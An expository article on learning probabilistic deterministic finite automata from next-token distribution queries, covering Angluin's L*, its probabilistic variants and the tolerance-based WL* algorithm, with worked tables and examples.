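# Query-based learning of probabilistic deterministic automata from next-token distributions

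## What does it mean to learn a probabilistic automaton by asking questions?

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a machine with finitely many states that generates strings one symbol at a time. Each state has fixed probabilities for the next symbol, and the current state and the symbol generated determine the next state. Query-based learning builds a PDFA as a stand-in for another system without looking inside that system. An algorithm, called the learner, queries the system and records the answers. It treats two strings as leading to the same state when the answers for both agree and continue to agree as the same symbols are added to each.

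Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can recover an ordinary accept-or-reject automaton exactly in this way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted her algorithm to systems that output probabilities and tried it on recurrent neural networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a vector of real numbers, which is hard to interpret, whereas a PDFA lists its states, transitions and probabilities in a table that may be small enough for a person to read.

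### Strings, language models and PDFAs

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols; the examples below use a and b. A string is any finite sequence of its symbols, including the empty string, ε. An end symbol, which is not in the alphabet, marks where a string stops.

In *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) define a language model as a function that assigns to every finite string a probability distribution over what comes next, either a symbol or the end of the string. This is called the next-token distribution because the symbols of a neural language model are usually called tokens. The function must return a distribution even after strings that the model would never generate. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) instead define a language model as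 a probability distribution over complete finite strings. The two definitions are usually interchangeable, but not when a model can keep generating symbols forever.

A PDFA is a language model with finite memory. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state. Each state has one next-token distribution, and each pair of state and symbol has exactly one successor state. A string therefore follows a single path from the start state, and the state where the path ends gives the next-token distribution after that string. The PDFA below has two states, starts in "even", and tracks whether the number of a's so far is even or odd.

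| State | a | b | end | successor on a | successor on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | odd | even |
| odd | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | even | odd |

The probability of a complete string is a product. Multiply the probability of each symbol at the state where the machine stands when it emits that symbol, then multiply by the probability of stopping at the last state. For a string x₁x₂…xₙ whose path runs through the states q₀, q₁, …, qₙ, with π(q, s) for the probability of s at state q,

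P(x₁…xₙ) = π(q₀, x₁) · π(q₁, x₂) · … · π(qₙ₋₁, xₙ) · π(qₙ, end).

To generate the string ab, the machine emits a from "even" (0.5), moves to "odd", emits b (0.25), stays in "odd", and then stops (0.05). The probability of ab is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.00625. Without the stopping factor, the product is 0.125, which is the prefix probability of ab, the chance that a generated string begins with ab.

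Determinism makes a PDFA faster to run as well as easier to read. In a nondeterministic weighted automaton, many paths can contribute to the same string, so each symbol requires a matrix multiplication, as Weiss and colleagues point out, while a PDFA needs only a table lookup.

### L* for yes/no languages

Angluin's algorithm, L*, learns a simpler kind of target, a regular language. A language in this older sense is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton with accepting and rejecting states can decide which strings belong to it. The learner knows the alphabet and can make two kinds of query. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, the hypothesis, and asks whether the hypothesis classifies every string correctly. The answer is either yes or a counterexample, a string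 that the hypothesis gets wrong.

Exact recovery is possible because of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, on which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) bases its account of L*. Call two prefixes u and v equivalent if, for every string w, uw is in the language exactly when vw is. Equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol a is appended to both, because if w is a continuation of ua, then aw is a continuation of u. An equivalence with this property is called a congruence. The theorem states that a language is regular exactly when this congruence has finitely many classes, and that these classes are then the states of the smallest automaton for the language. A learner can therefore identify the states of a hidden machine, without seeing inside it, by finding out which prefixes have the same accepted continuations.

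Because there are infinitely many futures to check, L* uses a finite list of suffixes and lengthens it when it proves too short. The learner records answers in an observation table, with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Each cell holds the answer to the membership query for the prefix followed by the suffix. Carrasco and colleagues colour the rows red or blue. Red rows are the candidates for states. Blue rows are the red prefixes extended by one symbol, and they show where the transitions lead.

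The table must be closed and consistent before the learner can read an automaton off it. It is closed when every blue row equals some red row. If a blue row equals no red row, a transition leads to a state that is not yet on the list, so the learner turns that row red and adds its one-symbol extensions as new blue rows. The table is consistent when any two red prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the learner appends the same symbol to both. If the extended rows differ, the two prefixes look like one state but would need different successors for the same symbol. When the difference appears after appending the symbol a, in the column for suffix s, the learner adds a column for a followed by s, which makes the rows of the two original prefixes differ.

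Once both conditions hold, the learner turns each distinct red row into a state, uses the blue rows to define the transitions, and makes an equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to the red rows and resumes filling in the table.

This process must end when the target is regular. Two prefixes with different rows have different futures, so the table never has more distinct rows than the target has classes. Each wrong hypothesis is followed by one with at least one more state, so a target with n classes permits at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) gives a resulting running time that is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample.

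### The same algorithm with probabilities in the cells

L* can be adapted to learn a PDFA by changing the answers to its queries from yes or no to distributions. In *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* by Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), a membership query for a string returns the target's whole next-token distribution after that string. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent when, for every continuation w, the distributions after uw and vw are identical. Carrasco and colleagues prove that this relation is also a congruence. Their table algorithm works with any equivalence relation on distributions, and when that relation is equality, it is exact L* with distributions as answers.

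In this example, the target is the parity automaton and the learner knows only the alphabet. It starts with ε as its only red row, the extensions a and b as blue rows, and the empty suffix as its only column.

| Prefix | Colour | Distribution over (a, b, end) |
|---|---|---|
| ε | red | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| a | blue | (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) |
| b | blue | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

The row for b equals the row for ε. The row for a differs from every red row, so the table is not closed. The learner marks the prefix a as red and queries aa and ab.

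| Prefix | Colour | Distribution over (a, b, end) |
|---|---|---|
| ε | red | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| a | red | (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) |
| b | blue | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| aa | blue | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |
| ab | blue | (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) |

Every blue row now matches a red row, and the table is consistent because the two red rows differ. The hypothesis has one state for ε and one for a. From the ε state, a leads to the other state and b loops back to the same state. From the a state, a leads to the ε state, since aa has the same row as ε, and b again loops. This is the target automaton, so the equivalence query returns yes. The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query.

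That run is too simple to use the rest of the algorithm. Suppose instead that the target counts a's modulo three, and that remainders 0 and 1 share the distribution (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) while remainder 2 has (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). The queries for ε, a and b all return the same distribution, so the table is closed and the first hypothesis is a single state with a loop on each symbol. This hypothesis is wrong about aa, after which the target gives the next a a probability of 0.7 and the hypothesis gives it 0.5. The learner adds a and aa as red rows. The rows for ε and a are still equal, but extending each by one a yields a and aa, whose rows differ. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds the suffix a as a column. In that column, the row for ε has the distribution after a, and the row for a has the distribution after aa. These differ, so the table now has three distinct red rows, and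 the second hypothesis is correct. Grouping prefixes by their next-token distributions alone would have permanently merged remainders 0 and 1, which make the same prediction about the next symbol and differ only in later predictions.

Weiss and colleagues arrange the same information a little differently. Their membership query returns a single number, the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Their table's columns are initially the individual symbols and the end-of-string symbol, so the first cells of each row together give one next-token distribution.

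### Samples, string probabilities and next-token probabilities

The learner in these runs had generous access to its target. Many learning methods assume only a sample of strings that the target generated at random. A learner using such a method cannot choose which prefixes to examine, and rare prefixes seldom appear in its data. Weiss and colleagues cite one sample-based method that needs about 13 million samples for a PDFA with two states and two symbols.

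Computation can be an obstacle as well as sample size. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a source that emits T − 1 random bits and then one more bit. The last bit is the parity of a secret subset of the earlier ones, flipped with some probability α below one half. Researchers widely believe that finding the subset from samples is computationally hard. Yet a PDFA can generate the source with a number of states that grows only in proportion to T, because it only has to remember the position and the running parity of the secret bits.

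The problem becomes easy when the learner can query conditional probabilities. The learner queries the distribution of the last bit after the history in which bit i is 1 and all the others are 0. If i belongs to the secret subset, the last bit is 1 with probability 1 − α, and otherwise with probability α. So T − 1 such queries reveal the subset. Kakade and colleagues prove a much more general result for hidden Markov models over two symbols, a class in which many hidden paths can produce the same string. Their generalization of L* uses exact conditional probabilities and some samples to approximate any such model in polynomial time. If the learner can only draw random continuations of histories it chooses, their guarantee depends on a further property of the model.

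*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast for a simple family of recurrent models. These models are hard to learn from samples under a standard cryptographic assumption, but they can be learned in polynomial time from next-token logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. According to *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), many language model APIs offer this kind of access, letting users submit any sequence and get back the logits for the next token.

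A learner might also ask for the probability of a complete string. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) describes a learner that uses these queries. It is easier to compute string probabilities from next-token distributions than the reverse. For a string of length n, the learner makes n + 1 next-token queries and multiplies one probability from each answer. To compute the probability of a symbol after a prefix from string probabilities, it needs the ratio of two prefix probabilities, each of which is a sum over infinitely many complete strings.

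String probabilities also work poorly as table entries. Each additional symbol multiplies the probability by another factor, usually well below 1, so it approaches zero as the string grows. In the parity automaton, this misleads a learner into both merging different states and splitting a single state.

| Prefixes compared | Same state? | Probability as a complete string | Probability that a comes next |
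|---|---|---|---|
| ε and aa | yes | 0.1 and 0.035 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| twenty a's and twenty-one a's | no | 0.00000276 and 0.00000069 | 0.5 and 0.7 |

The prefixes ε and aa have identical futures, but their string probabilities differ by a factor of 0.35, the probability of generating aa. Twenty and twenty-one a's lead to different states, but comparing their string probabilities with a tolerance of one in a hundred thousand would treat them as the same. Dividing each row by its prefix probability gives conditional probabilities, which differ by 0.2 between the two states however long the prefix is. Weiss and colleagues put conditional probabilities in the table to avoid these problems.

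Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, query next-token probabilities but still judge closeness by the probability of entire strings, because they want to bound the error on entire strings. This requires very small thresholds, down to 10⁻¹⁰ in their experiments. They also remark that adding a symbol to a string cannot raise its probability, but this is strictly true only of prefix probabilities. In the parity automaton, for example, aba has probability 0.00875 and ab has only 0.00625, because the automaton is more likely to stop in "even" than in "odd".

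### Strings that never end

Sometimes string probabilities lack the information altogether. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that, at the start and after every a, emits a with probability 0.7, emits b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it emits b's forever. The only finite strings it can produce are runs of n a's, each with probability 0.1 × 0.7ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These probabilities add up to one third, and the other two thirds of the probability goes to sequences that never end.

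The model could instead emit a or b with equal probability after the first b, still without ever stopping. Every finite string would keep the same probability, since runs of a's are unaffected and any string containing a b still has probability zero. But the next-token distribution after b would change from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0). A single next-token query after b therefore distinguishes the two models, which no number of string-probability queries can do. The learning algorithm in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) relies on a congruence over states that takes next-symbol distributions into account.

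If infinite sequences have total probability zero, the string probabilities determine the next-token distribution after every prefix with positive probability. Du and colleagues prove that a finite-state model meets this condition exactly when every reachable state has a path of positive probability to a stop. The parity automaton meets it because it can stop in either state. They also prove that transformers of fixed depth and recurrent networks with bounded activation functions always meet the condition. Recurrent networks with unbounded activation functions can violate it. In their example, the probability of stopping is positive at every step but shrinks so fast that finite strings receive only about 0.702 of the total probability.

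Even when no probability is lost to infinite strings, the probabilities of strings don't determine a next-token distribution after a prefix of probability zero, because the ratio that would define it is zero divided by zero. Under the definition Carrasco and colleagues use, a language model still has a next-token distribution after such a prefix, and two models are identical only if they agree after every prefix, including those with probability zero.

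### Exact comparison on a trained network

Exact L* requires queries on prefixes in the same class to return identical answers, which happens with a PDFA but hardly ever with a trained network. Weiss and colleagues note that L* would carry over directly if the target had only finitely many next-token distributions, since these could replace the "yes" and "no" answers of the original algorithm. But a recurrent network can reach an unbounded number of internal states, and so can produce an unbounded number of distributions.

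Suppose someone trains a network on strings from the parity automaton, and it learns them very well. After ε it might return (0.5003, 0.3996, 0.1001), after b (0.5001, 0.3998, 0.1001), and after aa (0.4998, 0.4003, 0.0999). These predictions are the same for any practical purpose, but a learner that tests equality treats them as three states. The row for b matches no red row, so the learner turns it red and adds rows for ba and bb, which match no red row either. Each repair of closedness creates two new violations, so the learner never builds its first hypothesis. Once it has turned every prefix of up to ten symbols red, it has 2,047 red rows for a process with two states. These rows form a tree with one node per string, which gives no information about strings the learner has not yet queried.

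Better training makes the discrepancies smaller but does not solve the problem, because an equality test fails however small they are. Mayr and colleagues cite small discrepancies between distributions as their reason for comparing them more coarsely. Weiss and colleagues treat two distributions as the same when no probability differs by more than a chosen tolerance.

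## How does the tolerance-based version of L* work?

Weiss and colleagues call their algorithm WL*, for weighted L*. It uses the same loop of table, hypothesis and equivalence query as L* and handles counterexamples the same way.

The difference lies in how the learner compares rows. Two probabilities are t-equal when they differ by at most t, the tolerance, which the user sets somewhere between 0 and 1. Two rows are t-equal when their entries are t-equal in every column. For rows u and v with entries uᵢ and vᵢ,

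u ≈ v when max |uᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ t.

A counterexample is now a string after which the hypothesis and the target differ by more than t in the probability of some symbol or of stopping.

With t = 0.1, the learner recovers both states of the parity automaton from the network trained on it. The network's distributions after ε, b and aa differ by less than 0.001 in every entry, so their rows match. The row for a differs from them by about 0.2, which is more than t, so it counts as a second state.

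Weiss and colleagues call the largest single difference the total variation distance. That name usually means half the sum of the absolute differences, which can be larger. For example, (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) are t-equal at t = 0.1 because their largest difference is 0.1, but half the sum of their absolute differences is 0.2.

WL* is complicated mostly because t-equality is not transitive. At t = 0.1, a probability of 0.6 is t-equal to both 0.5 and 0.7, but 0.5 and 0.7 are not t-equal to each other. Exact equality divides the rows into classes, and each class is a state. With t-equality, the learner has to decide which rows to group together, and Carrasco and colleagues point out that the resulting groups are not unique.

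Pasti, Karagoz and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by using exact comparison. Their weighted version of L* recovers the smallest automaton exactly if the target is a deterministic weighted automaton whose weights can be divided. WL* does not require exact recovery, so it can also be used on targets that have no equivalent finite automaton.

### Filling the table

The table has one row for each prefix in a set that at first contains only ε. These rows correspond to the red rows in exact L*. The starting columns give the next-token distribution after each prefix, and each longer suffix adds a column of probabilities from later predictions. For example, in the column ba, the cell for prefix p is the probability that a comes next after pb.

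Both conditions on the table carry over with t-equality in place of equality:

- The table is closed when, for every row p and every symbol σ, the row that pσ would have is t-equal to some row in the table.
- The table is consistent when, for every pair of t-equal rows p and q and every symbol σ, the rows that pσ and qσ would have are also t-equal.

To reach this point, the learner works through a queue that initially holds all the prefixes in the table. It always takes the one with the highest prefix probability, which is the probability that a string from the target begins with that prefix.

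If the learner takes a prefix that is not yet in the table, it compares the prefix with the existing rows. If one of them is t-equal to the prefix, the learner drops the prefix, because the transition leading to it already has a plausible destination. If no row is t-equal, the table is not closed, and the learner adds the prefix as a new row.

If the prefix is already in the table, the learner checks it for consistency against every row t-equal to it. If appending the same symbol to both prefixes gives rows that differ by more than t, the learner adds a column that separates the two prefixes, puts all the rows back in the queue and restarts the pass. If a prefix passes the check or has just become a row, the learner adds its one-symbol extensions to the queue. When the queue is empty, the table is closed and consistent.

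The order of the queue does not affect these conditions. It matters when the learner runs out of time, because the rows it has by then should be the ones the target visits most.

There may be several columns that would repair an inconsistency. Suppose that p and q are t-equal but that pσ and qσ differ by more than t in column s. Then σs separates p and q. The learner considers every row q that is inconsistent with p and every suffix σs that would separate them. For each candidate it computes the probability that the target continues p with σs and the probability that it continues q with σs, and it takes the smaller of the two. It adds the suffix for which this number is largest:

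score(σs) = min( w(pσs) / w(p), w(qσs) / w(q) ),

where w(p) is the prefix probability of p. A difference that appears only after a continuation the target almost never produces is a poor reason to create a state, and the user can set a threshold that rules such suffixes out.

Exact L* needs few columns because each column it adds to fix an inconsistency splits at least one class of equal rows. In WL*, a new column can separate rows p and q but leave both t-equal to a third row r, so the number of groups may not increase. Weiss and colleagues therefore prove a quadratic bound, under which a table with m rows gains at most m(m − 1)/2 columns beyond the starting ones, one for each pair of rows.

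The implementation stores the rows in a k-d tree, a search tree that sorts points by one coordinate at a time, because comparing each new prefix with every row to find t-equal ones would be slow on a large table. Each level of the tree divides one column into intervals of width 2t, so the learner compares the new prefix only with rows that could be t-equal to it.

The algorithm doesn't depend on how the target works internally. *Weighted lstar*, the code Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published with their 2019 paper, runs on any language model that provides a starting state, a function from a state and a symbol to the next state, and a next-token distribution for each state.

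### Grouping rows into states

Each state of the hypothesis is a cluster of prefixes from the table. The clustering must be deterministic, meaning that if p and q are in the same cluster, and pσ and qσ are both rows, then pσ and qσ must be in the same cluster as each other. Otherwise the state would have two successors for the same symbol. Every cluster must also be a clique, meaning that every pair of prefixes in it is t-equal.

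In exact L*, consistency guarantees determinism. In a conference poster on WL*, Weiss and colleagues remark that this guarantee is lost because t-equality is not transitive. Consistency ensures only that pσ and qσ are t-equal when p and q are, and two t-equal rows can still end up in different clusters.

There is always a trivial solution, which is to give every prefix a cluster of its own. It produces one state per row, and so an automaton as big as the table. WL* tries to do better in four steps:

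1. Cluster the prefixes roughly, by the closeness of their rows.
2. Split clusters until the grouping is deterministic.
3. Split any cluster that is not a clique.
4. Split again until the grouping is deterministic.

Any clustering method will do for the rough grouping. The implementation uses DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that grows clusters outward from points with enough neighbours, and sets the neighbourhood radius to t and the required number of neighbours to one. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, the Python library that supplies this version of DBSCAN, a point counts as its own neighbour, and the radius does not limit the distance between points in the same cluster. Every row therefore qualifies as a starting point, and two rows share a cluster whenever a chain of t-equal rows connects them. For example, rows at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 form a single cluster at t = 0.1, even though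 the first and last are 0.2 apart. The initial clusters are likely to be too large, which is acceptable because the later steps only split clusters.

To make a cluster deterministic, the learner appends a symbol σ to each prefix in the cluster and checks which clusters the extensions belong to. If they belong to k different clusters, it splits the original cluster into k parts, one per destination. If a prefix's σ-extension is not in the table, the learner queries it, finds the cluster that fits it best, and places the prefix accordingly. A split can give another cluster a second destination for some symbol, so the learner repeats the step until every cluster is deterministic.

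Under this measure, a set of rows is a clique exactly when the largest and smallest entries in each column differ by at most t, so checking for a clique doesn't require comparing every pair of rows. The implementation finds the column in which the cluster's entries are most spread out. If the spread exceeds t, it divides the spread by t, rounds up, and splits the cluster along that column into that many parts. At t = 0.1, a spread of 0.25 gives three parts.

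Determinism splits come before clique splits because they are unavoidable. Once clusters can only shrink, two prefixes whose extensions lie in different clusters can never share a state, since those extensions will still be in different clusters at the end. Making these splits early does no harm and may leave clusters that are already cliques. Splitting a cluster into cliques involves choosing where to cut, so it is better to do as little of it as possible.

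Cutting a cluster can also break determinism. Suppose p and q share a cluster, and their extensions pa and qa are in a cluster whose entries in one column run from 0.5 to 0.7. In that column, pa has 0.58 and qa has 0.62. At t = 0.1 the learner cuts the cluster at 0.6, which separates pa from qa although their entries differ by only 0.04. Now p and q have to be separated too, and the last round of determinism splits does this. The clusters remain cliques after these splits, because any part of a clique is a clique, so the procedure can end there.

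The result meets both requirements, but nothing guarantees that it uses the smallest possible number of clusters.

### Probabilities and missing transitions

The prefixes in a cluster may have slightly different next-token distributions, and the state needs a single one. WL* takes their average, weighted by prefix probability. Writing T(σ | p) for the target's probability of σ after p, the state for cluster c gives σ the probability

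π(c, σ) = Σ w(p) · T(σ | p) / Σ w(p),

where both sums run over the prefixes p in c, and σ can also be the end symbol. If c contains one prefix with prefix probability 0.3, after which a has probability 0.50, and another with prefix probability 0.1, after which a has probability 0.58, the state gives a the probability (0.15 + 0.058) / 0.4 = 0.52.

The formula's denominator is the expected number of times a string drawn from the target passes through a prefix in c, and the numerator is the expected number of times it does so and then continues with σ. An average of distributions is a distribution, so the probabilities at each state add up to 1 and the hypothesis is a PDFA. The construction also works for weighted targets that are not probabilistic, but the result is then only a weighted deterministic automaton.

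Transitions come from the table where it has the information. If p is in cluster c and pσ is a row, then σ leads from c to the cluster of pσ, and determinism ensures that every such p gives the same answer. But the learner dropped many extensions when it filled the table, and for some clusters no σ-extension is a row. In that case it takes the prefix p in c with the highest prefix probability and looks for the cluster that best matches pσ. It narrows down the candidates by going through these criteria in order and stopping at the first that some cluster meets:

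- The cluster would still be a clique with pσ in it.
- The cluster is not a clique but contains a prefix that is t-equal to pσ.
- The cluster contains a prefix that is t-equal to pσ.

If no cluster meets any of the criteria, all clusters remain candidates. The middle criterion can matter only while the learner is still splitting clusters, because the finished clusters are all cliques. If the table is closed, at least one cluster contains a t-equal prefix, so the fallback to all clusters applies only to tables that the learner had to leave unfinished.

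Ideally, the algorithm would choose the candidate cluster containing the row nearest to pσ, but Weiss and colleagues say their implementation picks a candidate arbitrarily to save time.

### A run with t = 0.1

Weiss and colleagues trace the algorithm on a small PDFA over the alphabet {a, b}, with a tolerance of 0.1 and no probability thresholds. The learner approximates an equivalence query by drawing up to 500 strings each from the target and the hypothesis and testing all their prefixes. The target is deliberately difficult because one state's next-token distribution is t-equal to those of two other states, which are not t-equal to each other.

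In her doctoral thesis, *Neural Sequence Models*, Weiss (2022) prints the full opening table, which has one row, for ε. Its entries (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are the probabilities of a, b and stopping. After a, the target returns (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), which differs from the ε row by 0.2 in the first entry, so a becomes a row. The remaining extensions, b, aa and ab, all have the same distribution as ε, so the learner drops them. The table is now closed and consistent, and the first hypothesis has two states, one for ε and one for a. From the ε state, a leads to the a state and b loops. From the a state, both symbols lead back to the ε state.

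This hypothesis alternates between its states as it reads a's, so after aaa it predicts (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), while the target gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Sampling soon finds this counterexample, and the learner adds aa and aaa as rows.

The rows for ε, aa and aaa are now identical, and the learner checks ε against aa. Appending a to each gives a and aaa, whose rows differ by 0.2 in column a and by 0.15 in column b. Both differences exceed the tolerance, so either suffix, aa or ab, would separate ε from aa. The target generates aa after ε with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and after the prefix aa with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the suffix aa scores 0.25. For ab, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.2, so it scores 0.125. The learner adds aa, which has the higher score and also the larger difference.

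| Prefix | a | b | end | aa | t-equal rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | aaa |
| a | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | none |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | aaa |
| aaa | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | ε, aa |

The new column separates ε from aa, as intended, but aaa is t-equal to both. The table is nevertheless closed and consistent. DBSCAN links ε and aa through aaa and returns the clusters {ε, aa, aaa} and {a}.

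This grouping is not deterministic, because ε and aa are in the same cluster but appending a to them gives a and aaa, which are in different clusters. This happened because the learner had dropped the row for aaaa. Consistency makes aaaa t-equal to both a and aaa, so its row would have linked them. The learner therefore separates ε from aa. The string aaa could go with either ε or aa, since it has no a-extension in the table and its row is 0.1 away from each of the others. It goes with aa, and the clusters are {ε}, {a} and {aa, aaa}, all of them cliques.

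The table supplies every transition on a, which leads from ε to {a}, from {a} to {aa, aaa}, and from {aa, aaa} back to itself. It has no rows ending in b, so the learner fills in the transitions on b by matching rows. The row for b would be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5), identical to that of aa, so b leads from ε to {aa, aaa}. To find where b leads from {aa, aaa}, the learner uses aa, the likelier of the two prefixes. The row for aab would be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6), which is within tolerance of the row for ε but identical to that of aaa, so b leads from {aa, aaa} back to itself.

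This second hypothesis therefore gives the distribution after bb as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), while the target gives (0.7, 0.25, 0.05). With bb as the next counterexample, b and bb become rows.

When b comes up in the queue, its row is identical to the row for aa. Appending b to each gives bb and aab. The probability that a comes next is 0.7 after bb and 0.5 after aab. This time the suffixes that separate b from aa are ba, with a score of 0.2, and bb, with 0.1. The learner adds ba.

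| Prefix | a | b | end | aa | ba | t-equal rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | aaa |
| a | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | bb |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | aaa |
| aaa | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ε, aa, b |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | aaa |
| bb | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | a |

The table is again closed and consistent. Now aaa is t-equal to ε, aa and b, but no two of those three are t-equal. DBSCAN puts all four in one cluster and a and bb in another. As before, the learner has to separate ε from aa to restore determinism. That leaves {aa, aaa, b}, which is deterministic but not a clique, because aa and b differ by 0.2 in the column ba. This column also has the widest spread, which is twice the tolerance, so the learner cuts the cluster into two parts, {aa, aaa} and {b}. The last round of determinism splits changes nothing.

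| Step | Clusters for the second hypothesis | Clusters for the third hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | {ε, aa, aaa}, {a} | {ε, aa, aaa, b}, {a, bb} |
| Determinism | {ε}, {aa, aaa}, {a} | {ε}, {aa, aaa, b}, {a, bb} |
| Cliques | no change | {ε}, {aa, aaa}, {b}, {a, bb} |
| Determinism | no change | no change |

The third hypothesis has four states and so eight transitions. Five come directly from the table. From ε, a leads to {a, bb} and b leads to {b}. From {b}, b leads to {a, bb}. From {a, bb}, a leads to {aa, aaa}, and from there a leads back to the same state. The learner fills in the other three by matching rows.

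No counterexample to this automaton exists within the tolerance, so sampling finds none. The automaton still differs from the target, which has at least six states because the prefixes ε, a, b, aa, aaa and aaaa all have different futures. It has one state for aa, aaa and aaaa, where the probability of a is 0.5. This probability is exactly right after aa and aaa. After aaaa the target's probability is 0.6, and the error of 0.1 is just within the tolerance. A learner that tested for exact equality would have received aaaa as a counterexample and continued splitting states.

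### A guarantee for every prefix in the table

By definition, a hypothesis that passes a true equivalence query is within t of the target after every string. If the query is approximated by sampling, this is only likely. Weiss and colleagues also prove a weaker result that does not depend on the query. For every prefix p in the table and every symbol σ, including the end symbol, the hypothesis and the target are t-consistent on pσ, meaning that the probabilities they assign to each successive symbol of pσ differ by at most t.

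The proof rests on three facts.

- Every prefix of a row is also a row. The table starts with ε, and the learner adds a prefix only as a one-symbol extension of an existing row or together with all the prefixes of a counterexample.
- When the hypothesis reads a row p, it ends in the cluster that contains p. This is true of ε, whose cluster is the start state. If it is true of a row r, and rσ is also a row, then the transition on σ from the cluster of r leads to the cluster of rσ, because that is how the learner defined it. The claim follows by induction on the length of p.
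- The probabilities at a state are within t of those after each prefix in its cluster. The cluster is a clique, so for any p in it, the values T(σ | q) for the other members q all lie within t of T(σ | p). A weighted average of numbers within t of T(σ | p) is also within t of it.

After reading a row p, the hypothesis is in p's cluster, where its probabilities are within t of the target's. Every shorter prefix of p is also a row, so the same holds after each of them.

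The argument requires only deterministic clusters that are cliques, not closedness or consistency. The learner can build such clusters from any table, including one it had to abandon halfway. Counterexamples are always useful because the hypothesis is guaranteed to be within tolerance after every row. A counterexample therefore cannot already be a row, so each one adds at least one row to the table. Unlike in exact L*, the proof does not guarantee that a counterexample also adds a state to the next hypothesis.

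The bound is looser just outside the table. Suppose the learner filled in a transition by matching, and the extension pσ is t-equal to one row r in the chosen cluster but not to the others. The state's probabilities are within t of those after r, which are within t of those after pσ. The hypothesis can therefore be wrong by as much as 2t after pσ, and finding the error requires an equivalence query.

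## What goes wrong when closeness is not transitive?

Suppose the tolerance t is 0.15 and three next-token distributions over a single symbol a give it probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, with the rest going to stopping. The middle distribution is t-equal to both of the others, but they differ from each other by 0.2 and so are not t-equal. A learner can group the middle distribution with either neighbour or with neither, and the tolerance does not determine which.

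Each choice is a clique partition, a division of the distributions into cliques. Given a partition, the learner can run exact L* and treat two distributions as equal when the partition puts them in the same clique. Carrasco and colleagues work through each choice on a target with three states, one for each distribution. The target starts in the 0.4 state. Reading the symbol *a* moves it to the 0.5 state, then to the 0.6 state, and never back to the start.

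| Groups | What happens to the states | States learned |
|---|---|---|
| {0.4}, {0.5}, {0.6} | all three make different predictions | 3 |
| {0.4, 0.5}, {0.6} | the 0.4 and 0.5 states agree now but differ after one more a | 3 |
| {0.4}, {0.5, 0.6} | the 0.5 and 0.6 states agree now and after any number of a's | 2 |

Grouping 0.4 with 0.5 does not reduce the number of states. The symbol *a* leads from the 0.4 state to the 0.5 state, which is in the same group, but from the 0.5 state it leads to the 0.6 state, which is not. L* therefore keeps the 0.4 and 0.5 states separate. Grouping 0.5 with 0.6 does remove a state, because the target never leaves that group once it has entered it.

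### Ties, order and shape

WL* groups the rows of a table rather than the distributions themselves, but the same choice arises on this target. Its first table has only the row for ε, since the row for a is t-equal to it. The counterexample aa then adds rows for a and aa. DBSCAN links all three rows through the middle one, and because the cluster has a spread of 0.2, the learner cuts it in two at 0.5. The row for a lies exactly there, so the size of the automaton depends on how the code treats a point on the boundary. If a falls on the lower side, the clusters are {ε, a} and {aa}, which are not deterministic, so the learner splits them further and ends up with three states. If a falls on the upper side, the clusters {ε} and {a, aa} are already deterministic, and the automaton has two states.

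How a tie is broken can also change how the states connect. In the run that Weiss and colleagues trace, the learner could have grouped aaa with ε instead of with aa in its second hypothesis. The clusters would then have been {ε, aaa}, {a} and {aa}, which are also deterministic cliques, and the a-transitions would have formed a cycle. Both versions have three states, but on a long string of a's the original reaches {aa, aaa} and stays there, while the alternative keeps returning to its starting state.

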